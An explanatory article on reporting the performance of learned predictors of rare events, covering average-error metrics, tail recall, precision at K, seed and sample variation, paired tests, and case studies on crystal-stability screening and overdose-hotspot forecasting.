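# Reporting the performance of learned predictors of rare events: seeds, paired tests and tail metrics

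## What a learned predictor is scored on, and where the score varies

A learned predictor is a model that takes its parameters from data and outputs a value, a score or a probability for new cases. Weather services use such models to forecast wind and temperature, and materials scientists use them to choose which crystals to make. Hospitals use them to score patients' risk, and public health departments use them to rank neighbourhoods by expected overdose deaths. In each setting, a small share of cases matters far more than the rest, such as a record storm or the few neighbourhoods where an intervention would save the most lives. However, papers commonly report the average error over all test cases from a single training run.

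A model can have a low average error and still miss every rare case. Its average error would also change with a different test sample, training sample or random start, sometimes by more than the difference between the models being compared. Judging a claim about rare events therefore requires a metric that is sensitive to them and some estimate of how much that metric varies by chance.

### Average error

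Write yᵢ for the true value of case i, xᵢ for the prediction and n for the number of test cases. Pointwise error is the gap between prediction and truth on each case, averaged over all cases. It comes in three common forms:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|
- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE, which brings the figure back to the units of the data

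Squaring gives large errors more weight. A single error of 40 adds as much to the MAE as 20 errors of 2, and as much to the MSE as 400 of them.

R-squared compares the model with a very simple rival, the rule that always predicts the mean ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (ȳ − yᵢ)²

A perfect model has an R-squared of 1, a rule that always predicts the mean has 0, and a model that does worse than that rule has a negative value. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R-squared as the standard metric for regression in any field, because an MSE of 0.7 means little to a reader who does not know the scale of the data. That is a fair argument for comparisons between datasets. On any one dataset, though, the denominator of R-squared is the same for every model, so R-squared ranks models in the same order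 as MSE and RMSE, as Chicco and colleagues note.

### Events, hits and misses

To score rare cases separately, the evaluator first has to define them. For a continuous quantity, a case is an event, or positive, if its true value passes a set threshold. The event rate, which is the share of cases that are events, can be very small. Huang, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, tested forecasts of fine-particle pollution at 79 Californian monitoring stations near wildfires. The median hourly reading was 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Only 0.28% of readings reached the US "Hazardous" band, which starts above 225.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

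Once the predictor also gives a yes or a no, every case falls into one of four groups. A classic set of counts comes from the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley issued for regions of the United States in the 1880s, which Stephenson (2000) re-examined in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
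| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections |

Finley counted 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts as correct, an accuracy of 96.6%. Gilbert replied in the same year that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a modern example of the same problem, in which a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990 when 1% of cases are events.

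Two ratios avoid the trap by leaving the correct rejections out:

- Recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of true events that the predictor flags
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flagged cases that are true events

Finley's recall was 28/51, or 0.55, and his precision was 28/100, or 0.28. The never-a-tornado rule has a recall of 0, and its precision is undefined (0/0) because it flags nothing. In other fields, recall is also called sensitivity, hit rate or probability of detection, and precision is also called positive predictive value. Meteorologists often report the complements. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the miss rate, which is one minus recall, and the false alarm ratio, which is one minus precision.

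Precision, unlike recall, depends heavily on the event rate. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a classifier that catches 80% of events and wrongly flags 10% of non-events has a precision of 0.889 when half of all cases are events, but 0.008 when one case in a thousand is. A precision figure from a test set that researchers have enriched with events therefore overstates the precision to expect in ordinary use.

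Tail recall is recall on the most extreme or rarest cases, and readers can interpret it only if the author states the threshold that defines those cases. Some users need a fixed number of places rather than every place predicted to exceed a threshold. A health department with money for ten neighbourhoods, for example, needs the ten ranked highest, whatever their predicted values. *Early Detection of COVID-19 Hotspots Using Spatio-Temporal Data* (2021) treats the true hotspots and the flagged US counties as two sets, and defines precision as the size of their overlap divided by the number of flagged counties. If the flagged set is always the K highest-ranked places, this becomes hotspot precision at K, the share of those K that are true hotspots. The predicted values affect it only through their order.

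### A worked example with 1,000 cells

An invented example shows how far these metrics can diverge. A map has 1,000 cells. In 990 ordinary cells, the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 80, and in the other 10 the true value is 110. Any cell above 100 counts as a hotspot, so the event rate is 1%. Model A is off by 2 on every ordinary cell and predicts 70 for every hotspot, an error of 40. Model B is off by 8 on every ordinary cell and by 5 on every hotspot.

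The average errors are:

- Model A: MAE = (990 × 2 + 10 × 40) / 1,000 = 2.38, and MSE = (990 × 4 + 10 × 1,600) / 1,000 = 19.96
- Model B: MAE = (990 × 8 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 7.97, and MSE = (990 × 64 + 10 × 25) / 1,000 = 63.61

To calculate R-squared, we also need the mean squared error of always predicting the overall mean, which is (990 × 40 + 10 × 110) / 1,000 = 40.7. The values of the 990 cells are spread evenly over a range of 80, so their variance around their own mean of 40 is 80²/12, or about 533.3. The average squared distance of all 1,000 cells from the overall mean is (990 × (533.3 + 0.7²) + 10 × 69.3²) / 1,000, or about 576.5. R-squared is therefore 1 − 19.96/576.5 = 0.965 for Model A and 1 − 63.61/576.5 = 0.890 for Model B.

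| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.38 | 7.97 |
| RMSE | 4.47 | 7.98 |
| R-squared | 0.965 | 0.890 |
| Hits / misses | 0 / 10 | 10 / 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Tail recall (threshold 100) | 0 | 1 |
| Precision (threshold 100) | undefined | 1 |
| Precision at 10 | 0 | 1 |

Model A never predicts more than 82, so it flags no cells. Ranking cells by its predictions also fails. About 99 ordinary cells have true values above 72, and even when Model A underestimates them, it predicts values above 70, which ranks them all ahead of every hotspot. An inspector working down this ranking would visit at least about a hundred ordinary cells before reaching the first hotspot. Model B predicts at most 88 for ordinary cells and at least 105 for hotspots, so both the threshold and the ranking separate them perfectly.

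Model A has the lower MAE because hotspots are 1% of the cells and get only 1% of the weight in the average, so its advantage of 6 on each ordinary cell outweighs its disadvantage of 35 on each hotspot. Model B would have the lower MAE only if hotspots made up more than about 15% of the map. With squared errors the break-even point falls to about 3.7%, because squaring gives more weight to the misses of 40. Those ten misses account for 80% of Model A's total squared error, which makes its RMSE nearly twice its MAE, while Model B's two figures are almost equal. Readers can look for the same gap in published tables. In the wildfire study, Huang and colleagues found that pretrained forecasting models used without further training had MAEs between 5.56 and 5.92, better than the 6.44 from repeating the last reading. However, one of them, Chronos-2, had an RMSE of 23.4 and a negative R-squared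 because it occasionally made very large errors.

Reporting error separately for parts of the range helps only if the parts are narrow enough. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of language models that predict people's questionnaire scores, reports MAE for the bottom quarter, middle half and top quarter of true values, because a model whose predictions drift toward the mean can have a competitive overall MAE. But in the 1,000-cell map, the top quarter contains 240 ordinary cells along with the 10 hotspots. Model A, the wrong choice, still scores better there, with an MAE of 3.52 against 7.88 for Model B.

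A more flexible option is to weight each error by the relevance of the true value, on a scale from 0 for common values to 1 for extreme ones. Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, report this weighted RMSE alongside the plain RMSE for equipment failures on Porto's metro. Alahyari and Domaratzki (2025), in *SMOGAN*, report a relevance-weighted sum of squared errors. With a relevance of 1 for hotspots and 0 elsewhere, that sum is 16,000 for Model A and 250 for Model B. With such all-or-nothing weights, however, a model that predicted 110 for every cell on the map would get a perfect score of zero, an example of what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

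Tail recall and precision at K can also give conflicting results. Suppose a third model matches Model A on ordinary cells but predicts 90 for each hotspot. Its tail recall at a threshold of 100 is still 0, but its precision at 10 is 1 because no ordinary prediction exceeds 82. The model ranks the hotspots correctly above the ordinary cells, but its predictions for them are too low. This doesn't affect a user who only ranks places, but a user who waits for a predicted value above 100 gets no warning.

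### Why squared error mutes extremes

Model A's behaviour, accurate on common cases and far too low on rare ones, is what one should expect from the usual way of training. Most models that predict a quantity learn by minimising squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean: the average of all outcomes that are possible given the inputs. The proof is short, and *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives it in general form. For an outcome Y and a prediction c, both given the same inputs,

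E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

The first term is the spread of the outcome, which no prediction can reduce. The second is zero exactly when c equals the mean.

Suppose a cell's measurements fit both a hotspot at 110, with a 10% chance, and an ordinary value of 50, with a 90% chance. The conditional mean is 56. Predicting 56 gives an expected squared error of 324, while predicting 110 gives 3,240. A model trained on squared error will therefore predict 56, even though this cell is ten times as likely to be a hotspot as the average cell on the map. Its prediction would exceed 100 only if the chance of a hotspot were above five in six. The model would also rank this cell below one that is certain to be at 60. A probability forecast, such as "10% chance of exceeding 100", would keep the information the user needs.

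Absolute error has a different optimum, the median, which Gneiting (2009) discusses in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. For the cell above, the median is 50. When a quantity is mostly small and occasionally very large, the median can be well below the mean, and low forecasts can then achieve a lower MAE. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and predicted its true conditional mean each day, the "optimist" always predicted 5, and the "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either name the target, such as the mean or a particular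 quantile, or disclose the score in advance.

Predicting the conditional mean mutes extremes even with unlimited data. Real datasets make this worse because they contain so few extremes that errors on them barely affect the training loss. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the training samples for HRRRCast, a learned regional weather model, were low-threshold events. To compensate, HRRRCast's developers multiplied the squared error on rain and radar reflectivity by a factor that rises smoothly from about 1 for common values to 3 for rare, intense ones. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) argues that rainfall needs a different loss, because squared error assumes symmetric, bell-shaped errors and permits forecasts of negative rain.

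Even an ideal conditional-mean forecast will look too low if an evaluator keeps only the cases where an extreme occurred, and the apparent bias never shrinks as the threshold rises. *Beyond the record* (2026) derives this result and notes that the selection of outcomes has changed, not the forecasts. Low predictions on extreme cases therefore do not prove that a model is faulty. Whether Model A can be improved depends on whether its inputs could have distinguished hotspots from ordinary cells, and Model B's success suggests that something could in this case.

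### Three sources of variation, and the claims they bear on

So far every score has been a fixed number. In practice a score depends on at least three things that could have been otherwise.

The score depends first on the test sample. Another draw of 1,000 cells from the same region might contain 6 hotspots or 15, and they might be easier or harder to predict. The score also depends on the training sample. Adding or deleting a few training cells can change some kinds of model a great deal, and the effect is probably largest for extremes because there are few of them. Finally, the score depends on the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds generally produce different models.

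*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) sets out these sources and adds a fourth, wrong labels in the test data. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, no model can have an error rate below that share. Wrong labels are especially harmful when events are rare, because at an event rate of 1%, mislabelling 1% of the ordinary cases creates about as many false events as there are real ones.

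Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. Dietterich separated a classifier, which assigns a class to each new case, from a learning algorithm, which takes in a dataset and produces a classifier. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells ships one fitted classifier and needs to know how well that classifier works. A company that sells e-mail software that learns each user's idea of junk mail ships a learning algorithm, which will train on data the company has never seen. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, restates the distinction for predictors of any kind and reduces the questions to three.

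| Claim | What the experiment has to vary |
|---|---|
| This fitted predictor is better than that one, on one task | The test sample |
| This learning algorithm is better than that one, on one task | The training sample and the seed, and also the test sample unless it is very large |
| This learning algorithm is better than that one, across many tasks | The tasks themselves, with the variation inside each task as a further source of noise |

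A mismatch between claim and experiment is easy to miss. If researchers train two neural networks once each and compare them on a large test set, they learn which of those two networks is better. The claim "our method outperforms the standard method" belongs in the second row of the table, and supporting it requires varying both the seed and the training sample. Running five seeds on a single training set meets only part of that requirement, because the training sample stays fixed. For neural networks, Williams recommends averaging the loss over random starts even when the question is about predictors. He also reports that, of five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference, only one compared models satisfactorily.

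### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and pairing

The standard error describes how much the average of a set of values would differ from one sample to the next, while the standard deviation describes how much the individual values differ from one another. For n independent values with standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. Model A's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 3.78, so the standard error of its MAE over 1,000 cells is 3.78/√1,000, or about 0.12. The formula fails if the cases are not independent. One of Williams's examples is a system that detects whether a given mouse is visible in its cage during each second of video. The test set has 20,343 seconds, but they come from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, and neighbouring seconds look much alike. Williams averaged the scores within each combination and set n to 176. With the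 same standard deviation, setting n to 20,343 would have made the standard error about eleven times too small.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that, over repeated studies, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a mean over many cases, the interval extends about two standard errors to either side, which puts Model A's MAE between roughly 2.15 and 2.61. Small samples give much wider intervals. Baygin and colleagues computed an interval of 0.348 to 0.933 for an accuracy of 0.700 on ten participants. The 1,000-cell map has the same problem in its tail, because the width of an interval for recall depends on the ten hotspots and hardly at all on the other 990 cells. An interval covers only the variation that went into it, so error bars over five seeds show the effect of the seed but not how the result would change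 with new test cases.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between two models at least as large as the one observed, assuming there is no true difference between them (the null hypothesis). Williams repeats the American Statistical Association's warnings that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure how large or important a difference is. With enough test cases, a trivial difference will have a tiny p-value. On the mouse data, Williams compared two classifiers on the probability they gave to the correct answer and obtained a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ in favour of logistic regression, a simple linear method, over a support vector machine. But the support vector machine's raw outputs were poorly scaled as probabilities. After he rescaled the outputs of all the classifiers, his analysis could no longer establish a practical difference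 in either direction.

Pairing means measuring two models on the same cases, folds or seeds (a fold is one of the parts into which cross-validation divides a dataset) and analysing the differences. Suppose one model has errors of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four regions, and another has 9, 19, 28 and 39. The second model is better in every region, by 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the standard error of the mean difference is 0.25. If the two sets of figures came from unrelated regions, the standard error would be about 9.1, much larger than the difference between the averages of 25 and 23.75. Pairing reduces the standard error because subtraction removes the difficulty of the regions, which both models share. Williams shows this algebraically for squared error, where the expected error on a case is the squared distance between the prediction and the conditional mean, plus the irreducible variance of the outcome,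 which cancels on subtraction. A paired test is a test on such differences, and some versions, such as the signed-rank test, do not assume that the differences follow a normal distribution.

Pairing removes only the noise that the two models share. Using the same seed for two different networks helps if the seed also fixes something they share, such as the data split, but probably does little if it only sets the initial weights of two unlike architectures. Pairing on test cases also doesn't account for variation that the experiment left out. With one training run per model and a large enough test set, a paired comparison can show almost beyond doubt that one fitted predictor beats another, but it may not show which method would win if both were trained again.

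## Crystal stability: lower average error, worse selection

Materials scientists can write down far more possible crystals than they can test. The standard computer test is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) report in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* that DFT uses up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer. A learned predictor estimates the same energy orders of magnitude faster, so researchers use one as a filter and run DFT calculations and laboratory tests only on the candidates it predicts to be stable.

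### Distance from the convex hull

A crystal's formation energy is its energy per atom relative to the pure elements it contains. A negative value means that the compound is more stable than the separate elements, but it may still be unstable relative to other compounds of those elements. Suppose elements X and Y form one known compound, XY, with a formation energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. On a plot of formation energy against composition, straight lines connect XY to pure X and pure Y, which are both at zero. These lines form the convex hull, which is the lowest energy that any mixture of known phases can reach at each composition.

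A new compound X₃Y sits halfway between X and XY, where the hull is at −0.20. If its formation energy is −0.17, it lies 0.03 above the hull and would lower its energy by separating into X and XY. If its formation energy is −0.22, it lies 0.02 below the old hull and counts as stable. A crystal is therefore stable if its distance from the hull is zero or negative, and stable crystals are the events in this task.

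The hull distance is usually a small difference between much larger energies. In *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) calculated formation energies and hull distances for 85,014 compositions in the Materials Project, an open database of DFT results. The formation energies had a mean of −1.42 eV per atom and an average deviation of 0.95, while the hull distances had a mean of 0.06 and an average deviation of 0.12. An error of 0.1 eV per atom is therefore small for formation energy but about as large as the typical spread of hull distances.

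### Small errors near the threshold

Five invented crystals show what this does to selection. All values are hull distances in eV per atom.

| | True distance | Model C predicts | Model D predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal 1 (stable) | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Crystal 2 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Crystal 3 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Crystal 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Crystal 5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
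| MAE | | 0.030 | 0.084 |
| R-squared | | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Model C misses the only stable crystal and wrongly labels two unstable ones as stable. Model D labels all five correctly because its large errors are on crystals far above the hull and raise their predicted energies even further.

In the 1,000-cell map, the hotspots had little weight in the average because they were few. Here the difficulty is that many candidates lie close to the stability threshold of zero. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04 (an MAE of about 0.032), a crystal 0.02 from the threshold gets the wrong label 31% of the time, while a crystal 0.10 away gets it 0.6% of the time. The number of wrong labels depends on how many candidates lie near the threshold and on the size and direction of the errors there, which neither MAE nor R-squared measures.

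### The warning from composition-only models

By 2020, several published models could predict formation energy from a chemical formula alone, with average errors similar to the disagreement between DFT and experiment. Bartel and colleagues tested five of them against a baseline whose only input was the fraction of each element. All five had a 27 to 74% lower MAE for formation energy than the baseline. The researchers then rebuilt the convex hulls from each model's predictions to classify compounds as stable or unstable. Labeling every compound unstable would have been 60% accurate. The baseline and four of the models were 58 to 65% accurate, and only the fifth, a graph neural network called Roost, did clearly better, at 76%.

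Bartel and colleagues report "false positive rates" of 25 to 38%. They define this rate as the chance that a compound predicted to be stable is not, which is one minus precision, whereas the term usually means the share of unstable compounds that a model wrongly flags as stable. They considered these figures far too optimistic for a real search, because about 40% of the compounds in the database were stable and the share among all conceivable materials is probably orders of magnitude lower.

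A harder test supports them. The researchers removed 267 lithium-manganese oxides, a family of interest for battery cathodes, from the training data. Nine of these were stable. No composition-only model found more than three, and the one that found three also raised 24 false alarms. When the researchers enlarged the pool to 13,659 candidates, each model flagged between 507 and 685 compounds, including only one or two of the nine. A random selection of that size would include at least one of the nine about a third of the time.

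The paper's explanation is that DFT errors are largely systematic. If a method overestimates the formation energies of all compounds of the same elements by a similar amount, the hull moves up with them and their distances from it barely change. The learned models' errors were closer to random, so they mostly did not cancel, and the models' MAE for hull distance was almost the same as for formation energy.

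Bartel and colleagues also tested the Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Network (CGCNN), which takes the crystal structure as input. It found five of the nine stable oxides with only six false alarms. However, it received structures already relaxed by DFT calculations, which move the atoms to their lowest-energy positions. In a real search, the model would be used to avoid those calculations.

### Matbench Discovery

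*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024, preprint) removes this advantage by giving models only the unrelaxed structure. Its original rules allowed training on anything in the October 2022 release of the Materials Project, which holds about 154,000 crystals. The test set, WBM, came from a simulated search in which its creators swapped chemically similar elements into known structures, relaxed the results with DFT and repeated the process five times. Removing implausible energies, duplicates and structures that matched the training data left 215,488 crystals. Of these, 32,942 lie on or below the Materials Project hull, an event rate of 15.3%. The labels somewhat overcount stable crystals, since only about 20,000 of the 32,942 remain stable once the new crystals compete with each other.

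The benchmark always measures distance from the DFT hull. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the error in hull distance therefore equals the error in formation energy, and systematic errors do not cancel as they could in the test by Bartel and colleagues. Using the DFT hull suits a filter that selects candidates for DFT calculations. To compare generated crystals with each other, *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) instead builds a separate hull from each model's own energies, because mixing DFT and model energies can make stability calls less accurate.

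Alongside the regression metrics, the benchmark reports precision, recall and their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also reports the discovery acceleration factor (DAF), which other fields call lift over random choice:

DAF = precision / event rate

Random selection has a DAF of 1. Perfect precision gives a DAF of 1/0.153, or about 6.5. This ceiling changes with the event rate, so DAFs from different test sets are not comparable.

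The table shows some of the results that Riebesell and colleagues published in 2025. MAE is in eV per atom.

| Model | MAE | R-squared | F1 | Precision | Recall | DAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 0.033 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.861 | 5.26 |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 0.689 | 0.613 | 0.514 | 0.758 | 3.36 |
| MEGNet | 0.130 | −0.248 | 0.510 | 0.452 | 0.585 | 2.96 |
| CGCNN | 0.138 | −0.603 | 0.507 | 0.436 | 0.605 | 2.86 |
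| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 0.019 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.693 | 2.56 |
| BOWSR | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.423 | 0.300 | 0.718 | 1.96 |
| Dummy | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.232 | 1.00 |

The first two models are universal interatomic potentials, which learn the forces on atoms as well as energies, so they can simulate the relaxation themselves. The next four learn only from energies. The dummy predicts the mean in the regression columns and assigns labels at random in the others.

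CGCNN+P is CGCNN with five randomly distorted copies of each relaxed structure added to the training set, all labelled with the relaxed structure's energy. This trains the network to predict the energy an unrelaxed structure will have after relaxation. Regression improved, with MAE falling from 0.138 to 0.113 and R-squared rising from −0.603 to just above zero, but precision fell from 0.436 to 0.392 and F1 from 0.507 to 0.500. Riebesell and colleagues attribute this drop to CGCNN+P's histogram of hull distances, which has a sharper peak at zero, where even a small error can reverse the label.

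"Worse" needs qualification, because CGCNN+P has the higher recall. The published rates imply that CGCNN flags about 46,000 crystals, 20,000 of them stable, and that CGCNN+P flags about 58,000, 23,000 of them stable. Roughly 23% of the additional flags are correct, which is well below CGCNN's precision of 44% but better than random choice. A team that wanted as many stable crystals as possible, and could run the extra DFT calculations, might reasonably prefer CGCNN+P. The F1 difference is only 0.007 and comes from one ensemble of ten networks per method, so retraining could plausibly reverse it. The drop in precision is much larger than the sampling error from a test set of this size.

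MEGNet and BOWSR are a clearer case. BOWSR uses the same trained MEGNet model to predict energies, but first searches for a lower-energy arrangement of the atoms. It has a better MAE and R-squared than MEGNet alone, but its precision is 0.300 instead of 0.452 because it predicts more than twice as many stable crystals as there are. Conversely, MEGNet and CGCNN have larger average errors than a rule that always predicts the mean, yet their selections contain nearly three times as many stable crystals as random selections of the same size. Riebesell and colleagues note that such models can still be informative about crystals far from the threshold.

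The preprint plots each model's average error against the true hull distance and shades the "triangle of peril", the region where the error exceeds the distance and the model risks mislabeling crystals as stable or unstable. All the models had larger errors on the unstable side, which leads to more false alarms than misses. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that the Materials Project contains too many stable crystals and biases models toward low energies. Teams with a fixed budget can avoid much of this risk by checking only the crystals predicted to be most stable. The DAF of EquiformerV2 + DeNS, the best model in the preprint, rose from 5.04 to 6.33 when only its 10,000 most stable predictions were counted.

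### The leaderboard in late 2026

The models have improved greatly since then. In late November 2026, the top-ranked entry on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had an MAE of 0.017, an F1 of 0.935 and a DAF of 6.09. The leaderboard's default ranking combines F1 with scores for relaxed geometry and for phonons, the vibrations of a crystal's atoms. Like most of the leading entries, the model was trained on about 113 million structures, many from outside the Materials Project.

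Rankings by MAE and by F1 now mostly agree, but there are still exceptions:

- ORB v3, AlphaNet-v1-OAM and MatterSim v1 5M all have an MAE of 0.024. Their F1 scores are 0.905, 0.901 and 0.862, and MatterSim, with the lowest F1, has the highest R-squared.
- ORB v2 MPA has an MAE of 0.028, against 0.018 for GRACE-3L-OAM-L, but both have a DAF of 6.04. GRACE has the higher F1 because it finds more of the stable crystals.
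- GRACE-3L-OAM-L has the best R-squared on the board and shares seventh place on F1.

Some of the smallest gaps between models may be noise. The top two entries on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard by F1, for example, differ by 0.002. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested fourteen interatomic potentials on 1.45 million metallic structures from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole chemical systems, since related alloys are not independent cases. Even with so many structures, the 95% intervals for F1 were about ±0.01 or wider, and those of most neighbouring models below second place overlapped.

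Hart and Pursley also found that some of the disagreement between energy and stability rankings came from faulty reference energies. For example, the model MACE-MPA predicted an energy for a collapsed iron structure that was 0.94 eV per atom below that of any sound one, which distorted the model's formation energies for all iron compounds. Screening out such errors reduced the average difference between a model's two ranks from two places to less than one. Orb-v3 still rose from ninth on energy to seventh on stability, and MACE-OMAT fell from sixth to eighth.

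### When a better regressor is enough

These results support the objection that the conflict between metrics should disappear if regression keeps improving. This is true in the limit, because a model labels every crystal correctly if each error is smaller than that crystal's distance from the threshold. The recent leaderboard also suggests that large reductions in average error usually improve selection, at least when the test crystals resemble the ones users will screen.

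A low average error does not guarantee good selection, however. A model could place every stable WBM crystal 0.1 eV per atom too high and predict all the others perfectly. Its MAE would be 0.015 eV per atom, better than any entry on the leaderboard, but it would miss every stable crystal less than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, but only a classification metric can rule it out.

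The correct labels can also be defined only to limited precision. Hart and Pursley compared three DFT databases and found median disagreements of 6 to 8 meV per atom on the same crystals. After they excluded the most extreme cases, the mean disagreements were 16 to 30 meV per atom. They therefore counted a crystal as stable if it lay within 25 meV per atom of the hull. They also scored one of the databases, Alexandria, as if it were a model predicting the labels in another, AFLOW. Its F1 was 0.913 on the structures the two share. Two learned models scored higher, which shows that they reproduce AFLOW's settings more closely than Alexandria does, not that they are more accurate than DFT.

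Better regression also cannot stop precision from falling as events become rarer, and a team that looks only at the DAF can mistake the fall for an improvement. On the WBM test set, eSEN-30M-OAM has a precision of 0.93 and a DAF of 6.07. With the same recall and false positive rate, at an event rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.07 but its DAF would be about 66.

The stability threshold matters just as much. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) describes a search that generated 119 million candidates and added 1.3 million DFT-checked compounds to Alexandria. It reports a 99% success rate at finding compounds within 0.1 eV per atom of stability, but only 74,000 of the additions, or about 6%, were new stable materials. Neither cut-off matches what chemists can make. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) reports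 that about 4.9% of the experimentally synthesised crystals in the Materials Project lie at least 0.43 eV per atom above the hull. It proposes a graded stability score, partly because a cut-off at 0.1 eV per atom treats distances of 0.11 and 1.0 as equally bad.

The objection is weakest when a search aims for exceptional materials and each round of results determines what to test next. *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (Borg, 2022) simulated such searches and found no clear connection between a model's RMSE and its success in guiding them. *From Prediction to Action* (Boley, Luong and Teshuva, 2023) found that random forests predicted better than Gaussian process regression on data like the training set, but Gaussian processes earned higher discovery rewards. The paper attributes such gaps to discovery rewards depending disproportionately on how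 well a model performs on exceptional materials.

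## Overdose deaths: choosing K places to intervene

A health agency trying to prevent overdose deaths has outreach workers, mobile clinics and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, for only some of the places it serves. Like a materials team that can run only a limited number of DFT calculations, it has to choose where to use its resources. Suppose its territory has S census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people each, and it can act in K of them. A model forecasts next year's deaths in every tract, and the agency acts in the K tracts with the highest forecasts. *Spatiotemporal forecasting of opioid-related fatal overdoses* (Heuton, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of making such forecasts, with K set at 100, enough to cover about 400,000 people.

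The agency's choice of K tracts depends only on how the forecasts rank them. A forecast that is exactly two deaths too high in every tract ranks them perfectly, but its RMSE is 2, which is worse than the 1.92 that Heuton and colleagues found in Massachusetts for a forecast of zero deaths everywhere.

### Precision at K

Hotspot precision at K measures the quality of the list the agency will act on. At a precision of 0.70, the agency spends 30% of its effort on places with less need.

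Moving the worst tract from first place to hundredth does not change the metric. This suits an agency that treats all K places alike, but not one that starts at the top and may run out of money. The metric also treats a tract with 15 deaths the same as one that only just passes the hotspot threshold, and a hotspot ranked 101st the same as one ranked last, although a slightly larger budget would have covered the 101st.

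Precision at K also cannot reach 1 when there are fewer than K hotspots. If only 60 tracts pass the threshold, a perfect list of 100 has a precision of 0.60, and a model that scores 0.54 has found 90% of the hotspots (its recall). If 90 tracts pass the next year, the same model's precision could rise to 0.70 while its recall falls to 78%.

Defining the hotspots as the K places with the most deaths removes this ceiling but makes ties a problem. When tracts average one or two deaths a year, dozens can tie at rank K, and the evaluator must choose arbitrarily which ones count as hotspots.

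### Best possible reach

Heuton and colleagues propose counting deaths instead of hotspots. Best possible reach (BPR) compares the model's list with the best list anyone could have drawn up with hindsight:

BPR = (events in the K places the model chose) / (events in the K places with the most events)

BPR runs from 0 to 1. Ties at rank K do not affect its denominator because tied places have the same count. An invented example with six sites and a budget for two shows how BPR differs from the other metrics. A site counts as a hotspot if it has at least three deaths.

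| | Actual deaths | Model E forecasts | Model F forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Site 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Site 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Site 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Site 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Site 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| RMSE | | 3.58 | 4.74 |
| Precision at 2 | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| BPR at 2 | | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| BPR at 3 | | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Model E chooses sites 3 and 4, which are both hotspots but had only 7 deaths between them. Model F chooses sites 1 and 5, which had 14. The best pair, sites 1 and 2, had 19, so BPR is 7/19 for Model E and 14/19 for Model F. Model F is better on BPR even though its RMSE and precision are both worse.

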